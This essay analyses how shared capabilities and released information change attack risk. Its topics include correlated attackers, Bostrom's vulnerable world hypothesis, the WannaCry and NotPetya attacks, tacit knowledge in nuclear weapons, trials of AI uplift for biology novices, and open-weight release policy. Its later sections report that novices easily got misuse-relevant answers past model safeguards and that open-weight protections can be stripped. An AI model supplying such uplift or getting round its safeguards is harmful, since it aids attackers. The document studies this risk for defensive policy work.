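Attackers who share a capability often share its obstacles too. Suppose that a common defence, such as a software update that nearly everyone has installed, blocks all of them with probability 0.9. If it fails, each attacker succeeds with probability 0.01. Any one attacker still has one chance in 1,000, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but the chance of at least one success is now

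0.1 × (1 − 0.99^N).

| Attackers | Expected successes | Chance of at least one, independent | Chance of at least one, common defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 10% |

Sharing a capability can also make attackers fail together. If 1,000 people follow the same flawed recipe, all 1,000 fail. The same could happen to people who take their instructions from a single AI model. On the victims' side, the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, observed that firms share vulnerabilities, so breaches occur across many of them in patterns that are hard to anticipate.

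A burglary insurer needs to know the expected number of successful burglaries. If each one costs $1 million, 1,000 attackers cause an average loss of $1 million, with or without the common defence. For an attack so destructive that a second one would add little harm, the chance of at least one success matters more than the expected number. The common defence lowers that chance from 63% to 10%.

However, correlation also makes successes happen together, which can raise the average cost. When the common defence fails, ten of the 1,000 attackers succeed on average. Suppose a repair team can deal with five breaches at a cost of $1 million each, and every breach after the fifth costs $3 million because nobody is free to help. Independent attackers would still cost about $1 million on average, since more than five almost never succeed at once. With the common defence, the average cost is about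 $2 million, although the expected number of breaches is the same.

Correlation also affects which precautions are worthwhile. Turning away half of the 1,000 attackers halves the expected number of successes whether or not their successes are correlated. If the attackers are independent, it also lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to 39%. With the common defence, that chance falls only from 10% to 9.9%, because 500 attackers are still enough to exploit almost any failure. Strengthening the defence so that it holds 95% of the time would cut the chance to 5%.

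### Sums, best shots and weakest links

Adding up successes and asking whether there was any success at all are two ways of combining what many people do. Economists have worked out the general problem for public goods. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, describes three rules that Jack Hirshleifer had analysed in 1983, and explains them with a walled city. Under the summation rule, the city has one wall, whose strength depends on the builders' combined work. Under the weakest-link rule, the height of the wall varies and only its lowest point counts. Under the best-shot rule, there are several walls and only the highest counts. If xᵢ is the effort of person i, the three rules are

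summation: x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

weakest link: min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

best shot: max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

Hirshleifer devised the rules for things people want more of, but they also apply to harm. Losses from fraud add up. The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that incidents of malicious cyber activity together cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. If total losses are the concern, a thousand unskilled fraudsters may matter as much as one highly skilled one.

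A catastrophe that requires great skill follows the best-shot rule. Suppose an attack works only for someone who scores at least 90 on a 100-point scale of competence. One person who scores 95 is enough, while a thousand people who score 40 pose no danger. Publishing a method that raises everyone's score by ten points makes a difference only if somebody already scores between 80 and 90. The formula for the probability of at least one success instead assumes that every attacker has some chance, so another thousand beginners would raise the danger. Which model is right depends on whether beginners fail through bad luck or because they lack the skill.

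Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, model attackers who follow the best-shot rule against defenders who follow the weakest-link rule. They apply the model to terrorism, where a single successful attack serves the terrorists' purpose and defeats the intelligence agencies. In equilibrium, only one attacker makes any effort while the others free-ride, and every defender makes the same effort. If each member of both groups values victory at $100, the active attacker spends $25, each defender spends $25, and each side wins half the time. Forty defenders would then spend a total of $1,000 against an attacker who spends $25.

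In this model, harm is the same with two attackers or 1,000, because the model assumes that all of them benefit equally from any one success. That assumption may fit members of a movement with a common cause, but burglars don't free-ride on one another, because each wants his own loot.

Containment follows the weakest-link rule because it fails as soon as the least careful holder lets a copy out. If 49 laboratories guard a dangerous file well and the fiftieth leaves it on a public server, the file gets out anyway. Adding holders makes a leak more likely even when all of them are equally careful. If each of 50 laboratories has a 99% chance of keeping the file secure for a year, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Varian shows that adding people also makes a weakest-link system less reliable when care is harder for some than for others, because a larger group is more likely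 to include somebody who finds it very hard.

The rules also affect how much people shirk. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules. As theory predicted, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule, where no one else can make up for a person who shirks, and highest under the best-shot rule. But this helps little if one of the holders doesn't mind a leak, because in Varian's model the person with the lowest benefit relative to cost determines how reliable the whole system is.

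In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues discuss the possibility that powerful states will form a "privileged group", whose members gain enough from a public good to provide it whether or not others help. A few well-meaning states could provide safety research this way, since one country can pay for it and all can use it, but they cannot keep a file contained on their own if a careless holder elsewhere has a copy.

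Many cases lie between the three rules. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats the weakest link and the best shot as extremes and also considers "weaker-link" and "better-shot" cases. Computer extortion is probably a better-shot case, since a skilled gang takes far more than an average one, but average gangs still add to the total harm.

### Crowding

Even when losses add up, attackers may compete for the same victims. Economists call such harm depletable, because a burglar who empties a house leaves nothing for the next burglar.

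Suppose that there are 1,000 victims, that each has one thing worth stealing, and that every attacker picks a victim at random. The expected number of victims who lose something is

1,000 × (1 − 0.999^N).

The same formula for at least one success applies to each victim separately. About 95 victims suffer a loss with 100 attackers, 632 with 1,000, and 993 with 5,000. The last 4,000 attackers add fewer victims than the first 1,000. As the number of attackers rises from 100 to 5,000, the average attacker's takings fall from 95% of one victim's property to 20%.

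Falling takings may also discourage new attackers. If an attempt costs a fifth of what one victim's property is worth, attackers have a reason to keep joining until there are about 5,000 of them, much as boats keep joining an open fishery until the catch no longer covers the cost of fuel. By then the victims have lost almost everything, so this limit barely protects them. Crowding also gives no protection against people who want to destroy rather than steal, unless they have few targets.

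A new capability can increase the number of attackers by making attacks easier. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the outcome depends on each side's cost of effort relative to what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible and the attacker keeps attacking. For example, if the defender's ratio is 0.2 and the attacker's is 0.5, nobody attacks. A free tool that cuts the attacker's costs to a fifth lowers the attacker's ratio to 0.1, which makes the target worth attacking. With a widely used product, this may happen to many targets at once.

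### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers the extreme case, in which knowledge that many people can use is destructive enough to ruin civilisation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

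Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

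Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. His argument depends on what he calls the apocalyptic residual, the people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Their possible motives include hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and plain curiosity. He argues that if a randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause such destruction, a large population will almost certainly contain many who do. At a hypothetical rate of one in ten million, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 of them.

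A single attacker could not devastate civilisation, because planting bombs in hundreds of cities without getting caught would be very hard. Eight hundred attackers could do it by destroying one city each, so the harm is the sum of their attacks. Bostrom contrasts this with "moderately easy bio-doom", in which five semi-skilled people need a year to produce a biological agent and one release would kill billions. Only one group has to succeed, so he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. If building one small nuclear bomb also took five semi-skilled people a year, most cities would probably survive.

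Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?*, add that halving the apocalyptic residual would not halve the risk, since in many cases a lone individual could devastate civilisation. If ten groups each have an independent 50% chance of succeeding, removing five of them lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99.9% to 97%. But removing five halves the risk, from 1% to 0.5%, if each group has one chance in 1,000. Their claim therefore holds for weapons that are easy to use, but not for difficult ones, where reducing the number of people who try may be well worth the effort.

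Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about the paper, he notes that many people in technology believe small groups are becoming able to do more damage, but says he has yet to see a data series showing this trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapon lethality and found that nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle. Sandberg added that heavier weapons need large support teams and that he had found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

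The flat trend in lethality per dollar is good evidence against the claim that the danger is already growing. Bostrom's paper doesn't make that claim. It says that nobody has yet drawn a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A flat trend in past weapons is weaker evidence about a discovery that would break the trend. Lethality per dollar also includes the cost of making the weapon, which someone who copies a stolen file doesn't pay.

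Hanson also worries about basing policy on unlikely extremes. He cites the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law" and notes that in other unlikely extremes, stronger government is itself the disaster. Bostrom says his argument cannot settle policy alone, but the remedies he considers include very extensive surveillance, so Hanson's objection bears on the main practical use of the hypothesis.

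Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, questions the two random processes in the argument. He thinks the urn is a crude model of technology, since researchers could map which possible inventions lie near one another and identify the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. He also warns against treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group, because experiences lead people to join it, and he proposes that totalitarianism is an important one. N in the formula would then depend partly on policy, and surveillance intended to stop attackers might create more of them. Ćirković offers this as an addition to Bostrom's framework, not a refutation, and the central step still holds, because even a much smaller residual would be too large if one person were enough to cause a catastrophe.

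### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

Nothing on Bostrom's scale has happened, but in 2017 separate groups used one leaked tool within a few weeks of each other. The tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows and was among the hacking tools that the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost in what Fortune (2017) called a devastating security breach. In March 2017, Microsoft released an update that fixed the flaw. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*.

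WannaCry, a ransomware attack that began on 12 May, locked the files on infected computers and demanded payment to release them. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, and that a security researcher activated a kill switch the same evening. *Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack* (Johnson, 2017) gives a range of 200,000 to 300,000 computers in at least 150 countries, and cites an estimate of more than $1 billion in damage over the first four days. The damage estimate came from a company that sells protection against phishing, so it is best treated as rough. According to the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the attack disrupted at least 34% of National Health Service trusts in England and caused an estimated 19,000 or more appointments to be cancelled. The US government attributed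 WannaCry to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea, and an official told Fortune that it did so with a "very high level of confidence".

NotPetya followed on 27 June. It struck Ukraine and then spread uncontrolled to dozens of unrelated companies (The Maritime Executive, *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection With NotPetya Attack*). It reached about 200,000 computers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week Review* (2018). The British and American governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House, quoted by CNN (2018), put the damage at billions of dollars. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Axios also cites the security firm ESET's figure that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine.

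North Korea's use of EternalBlue in WannaCry left the exploit just as available to Russia for NotPetya. There is also little sign that the attackers crowded each other out, since a firm harmed by one could still be harmed by the other. CCDCOE's *WannaCry (2017)*, an entry in a collection on law and cyber operations, lists the delivery company FedEx among WannaCry's victims, and CNN lists it among NotPetya's.

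Microsoft's update, the common defence, gave only partial protection. It had been available for about two months before WannaCry, but eWeek notes that not every organisation had installed it. The ICO reports that the health service organisations WannaCry infected all had the same weaknesses, and this kind of shared exposure makes attacks succeed together. The kill switch worked only against WannaCry and did not disable the leaked tool, which a different program, NotPetya, also used.

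Most of the recorded losses come from two groups, both working for governments, so a model with 1,000 equal attackers would describe these events badly. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of one Russian military intelligence unit, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020). Good Morning America (2020) reports that NotPetya caused nearly $1 billion in losses to three victims named in the indictment. Losses from different attacks still add up, but a few capable attackers can account for most of the total.

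However, not all of that damage counts as harm from the leak. Prosecutors said the same officers had also deployed other destructive programs, Killdisk and Industroyer, so they could probably have attacked Ukraine in 2017 without EternalBlue. No published loss figure isolates the harm the leak added.

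## What an attacker still needs after a release

Anyone who downloaded EternalBlue had a working program. Most hazardous information is less complete, and a reader who wants to do harm has to supply what is missing. How much is missing depends partly on the form of the information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies harmful truths by form, and separately by the kind of harm they lead to.

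### Data, ideas, attention and templates

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can come from a general idea alone. For example, a well-prepared developer may need only the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission, because he can work out the rest. Sometimes a demonstration is enough, because a rival who learns that a bomb has exploded knows that one can be built.

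An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that is already public. There are many ways to do harm, and an attacker has to find an effective one. If a government constantly talks about defending the country against viruses, an attacker can infer that viruses deserve more study than conventional explosives. A template hazard arises when people can imitate an example without needing a description of it. Bostrom mentions bad role models and firms that copy how a competitor organises its work.

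An enemy hazard can take any of these forms, because Bostrom defines it as any information that makes an adversary who learns it more dangerous. Military research often creates enemy hazards, since spies may obtain the design of a new weapon and the side that invented it may later face it in battle. Bostrom suggests that the United States might choose not to press ahead with electromagnetic pulse weapons. The country relies unusually heavily on electronics, so its adversaries would gain more from such weapons than it would.

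A government can still use secrecy after a leak to protect details that have not spread, the next version of a weapon, and knowledge of how its laboratories work. But after Hiroshima, no government could have made the world forget that atomic bombs work.

With an attention hazard, late secrecy may make matters worse, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the information is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996) describes a more serious case from 1979, when the US Department of Energy went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article that guessed at how the hydrogen bomb works. The attempt failed, drew attention to the guesses and in effect confirmed some of them. Collecting information about the bomb became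 a libertarian cause, and a student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a secret report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

Bostrom catalogues the harms information can cause, but does not try to judge how common or serious they are or weigh them against the benefits. He thinks the best response is often to do nothing, since society may be spending too little on gathering and spreading information even after all the hazards are counted. Something can therefore be an information hazard in his sense and still be worth giving away for free, as Arrow recommended.

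### The scarcest input

An attacker who has the information also needs rival complements, which are inputs that nobody can copy freely. They include materials, equipment, money and skilled labour. A simple model gives each input a score equal to the percentage of what the attack requires, with a maximum of 100. If k is knowledge, m materials, e equipment, f money and s skill, the attacker's capability is

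min(k, m, e, f, s),

and the attack is possible only when this reaches 100. This is the weakest-link rule again, applied to one attacker's inputs instead of many people's efforts.

Suppose that somebody publishes a method, which raises everyone's knowledge score to 100. The table shows the effect on two invented groups.

| | Knowledge | Materials | Equipment | Money | Skill | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
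| Group A before | 40 | 10 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Group A after | 100 | 10 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Group B before | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Group B after | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Publication saves Group A some research time but brings it no closer to an attack. Group B lacked only the method, so publication removes its last obstacle.

The materials and skills an attack still requires also determine how many readers become attackers. Suppose that 1,000 people want to attack and all of them read a recipe for a poison. If 20 can get the materials and only one of those 20 has the skill, publication creates one attacker. If they instead download a finished program for breaking into computers, and 300 of them know enough to run it, publication creates 300 attackers.

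Nonrival knowledge leads to unlimited harm only when the other things an attack requires are plentiful. Even skilled attackers may have to share scarce materials. If the world's unguarded stock of an ingredient is enough for three attacks, a published recipe allows at most three, however many people read it.

The other things an attacker needs may become plentiful later. If Group A's other scores all rise to 100 over the next 20 years, its capability will be 100 if the method is public and 40 if it has stayed secret. So a release that adds nothing today can still do harm later, and nobody can undo it when conditions change. Bostrom gives the example of the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus, which are public while the machines that make DNA keep getting better and easier to obtain. A sequence that very few people could use when scientists published it becomes more dangerous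 as the equipment spreads.

The minimum rule overstates the constraints on attackers, because they can often substitute one input for another. They can use money to buy equipment and hire staff, and a patient group can make up for a lack of expertise by trial and error. The rule is most accurate over short periods, before attackers have had time to make these substitutions.

### Tacit knowledge and the atomic bomb

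Written information about nuclear weapons has been plentiful since 1945, when the US government published a history of its wartime bomb project. According to MacKenzie, a schoolteacher reportedly used that history in 1946 to calculate the size of an atomic bomb, and undergraduates have since drafted roughly feasible designs from unclassified documents. Yet by 1995 only six countries had exploded a nuclear device, and about three others had been able to build one.

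The obvious explanation is a shortage of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The workforce that built the American plutonium reactors at Hanford peaked at 45,000 people.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that skill has been a second constraint. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not put into words and perhaps cannot. Most cyclists can't explain how they stay upright, and children don't learn to ride from written instructions. Such knowledge is rival, like the ability to add in Romer's example.

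Part of Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, whose physicists expected the hard part to be producing the plutonium and uranium. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, reports that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

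They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that they still needed human judgement despite their computer simulations, some a million lines long. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, he adds, the country had only about 50 people with this level of knowledge.

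The remaining evidence comes from countries that tried to copy an existing bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. The Soviet Union had some of Europe's best physicists, and Stalin gave the work top priority, but the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain had the help of scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but its attempt to copy the bomb also took longer than the original and produced a significantly different design. According to US officials, China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that had already exploded successfully, and the Pakistanis still needed several years to master it.

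Iraq's nuclear weapons programme is the closest thing to a test of the limiting-input model. It began in the mid-1970s and was well funded. Its staff searched the scientific literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs and bought specialised equipment from Western companies, but Iraq still had no bomb by 1991. In a chapter on the subject, MacKenzie and Spinardi call a lack of skilled personnel the programme's "Achilles heel". But skill was not the only problem, because an Israeli air raid in 1981 had disabled the reactor that may have been Iraq's intended source of plutonium.

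The copying times are weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than they first appear. Nearly every country on the list had to produce its own plutonium or uranium while it was designing the bomb, so nobody can say how much of the Soviet Union's four years the design took. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, and also that designers who wanted to keep testing bombs had a motive to stress human judgement. The minority who favoured a test ban, however, did not dispute that judgement was important.

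The American laboratory at Livermore, founded in 1952, could draw on the national stock of materials and had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Dennis reports that its first two tests still failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device stayed standing. But novelty may explain the failures just as well as inexperience, because Livermore's designers had deliberately tried to make something very different from the Los Alamos bombs.

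MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if all nuclear weapons design work stopped for about two generations, the people with the tacit knowledge would die without passing it on. Anyone who wanted the weapons after that would have to reinvent them to some extent, even if they had the documents. So the ability to use a published blueprint might fade even if a government can't recall the blueprint itself.

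They qualify this conclusion. Future designers would know that a bomb is possible, which the first designers did not, and could learn many of the skills in the nuclear power industry or in conventional weapons work. A crude device might also need much less skill than the sophisticated weapons their interviewees had designed. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that anyone who obtained the nuclear material could make a crude bomb with readily available equipment. Teller dismissed the idea of a bomb built in a garage as a myth, and Taylor later co-authored an analysis that put more emphasis on the skills a terrorist group would need. As far as anyone knows, nobody has tried to build such a bomb, so how much skill it would take remains an open question.

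Dennis reaches a more modest conclusion than MacKenzie and Spinardi. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will cause more early failures and make the programme slower and more expensive. The delay gives other governments time to notice and respond. In the limiting-input model, a low skill score would then rise gradually with time and money, and the practical question would be how quickly.

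### When expertise can be copied

A technique can also become easier for everyone. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a technique for copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the technique into equipment that any laboratory can buy, and users now need only learn to operate the machine. But a PCR machine is still a rival good, so every laboratory needs its own.

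A trained AI model can replace some skilled labour without this limit. A human expert can advise only a few groups at once, and may refuse or call the police. Once a developer has published a model's weights, any group with the computing power to run the model can take advice from its own copy. In the limiting-input model, publishing a recipe raises only k, but publishing an AI model may also raise s.

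How much a model raises s depends on the work. A model communicates in words and images, so it can't give a user steady hands, but it can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. An apprentice gets some of the same help from a master, and it may shorten the trial and error through which people acquire tacit knowledge. With software, a model can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, so the user may not need to acquire the skill at all.

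The limiting-input model therefore gives very different results for computer intrusion and biology. Suppose two novices each have a skill score of 20. One wants to break into computers and already has a laptop and an internet connection, so every input except knowledge and skill is at 100. An AI model that can carry out the whole intrusion would remove the remaining constraints. The other wants to make a biological weapon and has a materials score of 10. Even an AI model that raised this novice's skill to 100 would leave their capability at 10.

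Real intrusions still need some rival inputs. Running a model for long periods takes computing time, and an extortionist has to collect the money without getting caught. But these inputs are much easier to obtain than a laboratory and dangerous materials, and buying them attracts less notice.

### Novices at a computer

Two trials published in February 2026 measured how much AI models help novices in biology, one on computer-based tasks and one in a physical laboratory. Both used models from around mid-2025.

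*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of difficult problems relevant to biosecurity. Some were multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, while others required programming. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between using AI models and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked under only one of these conditions.

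Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. That comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. The safeguards did little to stop the novices, since 89.6% of them reported little difficulty obtaining information relevant to misuse.

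### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

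Together, the five tasks imitated making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants worked alone and received objectives but no instructions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and could try each task as often as they liked, but they had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

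The trial had only nine successes, though, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues found more signs of benefit in the separate tasks. The group with AI models had the higher success rate in four of the five. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate in 21 of them.

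To make better use of the data, they then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI assistance multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

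For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model gives a multiplier of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. At a 6.6% success rate without AI, 66 of 1,000 similar novices with the same laboratory would succeed. With AI, the multiplier raises this to about 87, with an interval of about 46 to 155. Few groups of would-be attackers have such a laboratory, so these figures are of little use for estimating how many attacks to expect.

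The researchers had supplied the laboratory, equipment, materials and time, so the scores for materials, equipment and money were all close to 100. More than 90% of the participants still failed. Most of them must have lacked the necessary knowledge and skill, and AI models helped only a little with that.

The participants' records help explain why. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. People with AI models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. A video can show how to hold a pipette, which is hard to convey in text.

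The figures 4.16 and 1.4 aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of answers while Hong and colleagues measured the completion of physical tasks. The gap between them therefore doesn't measure how much laboratory work depends on rival inputs. But the limiting-input model does predict a lower figure for physical tasks, since someone still has to carry out even a correct instruction.

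### What the laboratory trial leaves open

Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the laboratory work ended, and AI models have improved considerably since then. Some of the failures they recorded came from the models' mistakes. A model that reliably named the right materials would remove one obstacle in the DNA task, though it would not improve anyone's manual skill. The trial can't show how large the improvement would be. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to the models the participants used and the way they used them, and should not be treated as a limit for models released in 2026.

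Users may improve too. In the trial, people without AI models became more convinced over the eight weeks that AI would have helped them, while those with the models became less convinced that they were helping. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often did better alone, which suggests that more practised users could get more out of the same models.

According to Zhang and colleagues, people in Anthropic's internal trials did notably better on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 than without them. This uplift contributed to the company's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The result doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, who note that most public human studies have tested planning and finding information, not laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues also point out that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

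An AI model that has little effect on novices could still have a large effect on well-resourced attackers. Suppose a model adds 20 points to anyone's skill score. A novice with a skill score of 20 and a materials score of 10 gains nothing, because materials still limit them. A state programme with a skill score of 80 and everything else at 100 can now carry out the attack. Iraq in the 1980s had money, equipment and documents but too few skilled people, and a programme in that position might gain a great deal from expertise it could copy. A programme whose staff already knew everything the model could tell them might work faster but would gain nothing else.

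Hong and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of AI in growing cells depended on previous biology experience. But 84% of their participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point experience scale, so the trial included few people with enough training to reveal such a difference.

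## What withholding achieves when others can find the same capability

In the limiting-input example, Group B lacked only the method for an attack, so secrecy held it back until it could find the method elsewhere. Secrets often get out. Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence the American bomb design, and the Shadow Brokers published a tool that the NSA had meant to keep for itself. Other people may also make the same discovery independently.

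A developer can lose control of an AI model's capabilities in similar ways. Somebody may steal or leak the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, Meta's Llama 3.1 reportedly leaked before its planned release, and a model of that size fits on a USB stick. A competitor may also distill the model, which means training its own model on the original's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling from Anthropic. Or a rival may build an equally capable model and publish it, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step. After that, no American laboratory could keep that level of ability out of circulation.

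Each additional route shortens an attacker's average wait. Suppose an attacker would wait an average of two years for a leak and two years for a rival's release. If the two are independent and each is equally likely to happen at any time, the average wait for whichever comes first is one year. A developer who made leaks impossible would lengthen the average wait to two years, but no further. Withholding therefore usually delays access, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts and who has to wait.

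### Marginal harm

The marginal harm of a release is the harm it adds to what would have happened without it. Suppose a gang would do $10 million of damage a year with a certain tool, but would find an adequate substitute in six months anyway. Releasing the tool today adds $5 million of harm, because withholding it would only delay the gang by six months. If a second gang could do the same damage but would never find a substitute, withholding the tool would prevent $10 million of harm every year for as long as the tool works.

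Commey credits Sayash Kapoor and colleagues with arguing in 2024 that the risk of an open model must be measured against its substitutes. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus in favour of this approach, which most of the AI literature calls marginal risk. The report cites early studies in which people with 2023 chatbots found information relevant to biological weapons at about the same rate as people with only the internet. But it says the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion significantly increased the production of sexual images of children and non-consenting adults.

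The same report warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which many small increments add up to a large risk. Suppose a regulator approves any model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious attack, compared with the models already available. Because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, twenty approved releases can raise that chance from 1% to 3%.

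Marginal harm still correctly measures what one release changes. The problem is judging each release only against a baseline that earlier releases have raised. The report proposes first setting a tolerable level of risk, then comparing the marginal risk with that level. In the example, a ceiling of 2% would stop the releases after the tenth. Better defences could lower the total risk again and allow more releases.

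The baseline is also hard to measure. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that such comparisons need a shared account of what would otherwise have happened, which is often hard to establish. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with the alternatives. It adds that a comparison on release day can't settle how much harm will follow, because users can train the model further and weaken its protections. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

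### Whom withholding delays

Commey points out that withholding an AI model may delay defenders as well as attackers, although people who favor withholding often argue that delay gives defenders time to prepare. He models how long each group waits and compares the two.

He divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal model weights or obtain a foreign model. Opportunistic adversaries attack only when access is cheap and easy. Distributed defenders are the many organisations and software maintainers who protect computer systems, often with little money.

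A laboratory that already has a dangerous model can choose among four policies:

- Controlled access, in which the laboratory hosts the model or admits only approved users.
- A defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and the public gets the weights later.
- Safeguarded open weights, which the laboratory publishes at once with protections that a skilled user can remove.
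- Minimally restricted open weights, which it publishes at once with few protections.

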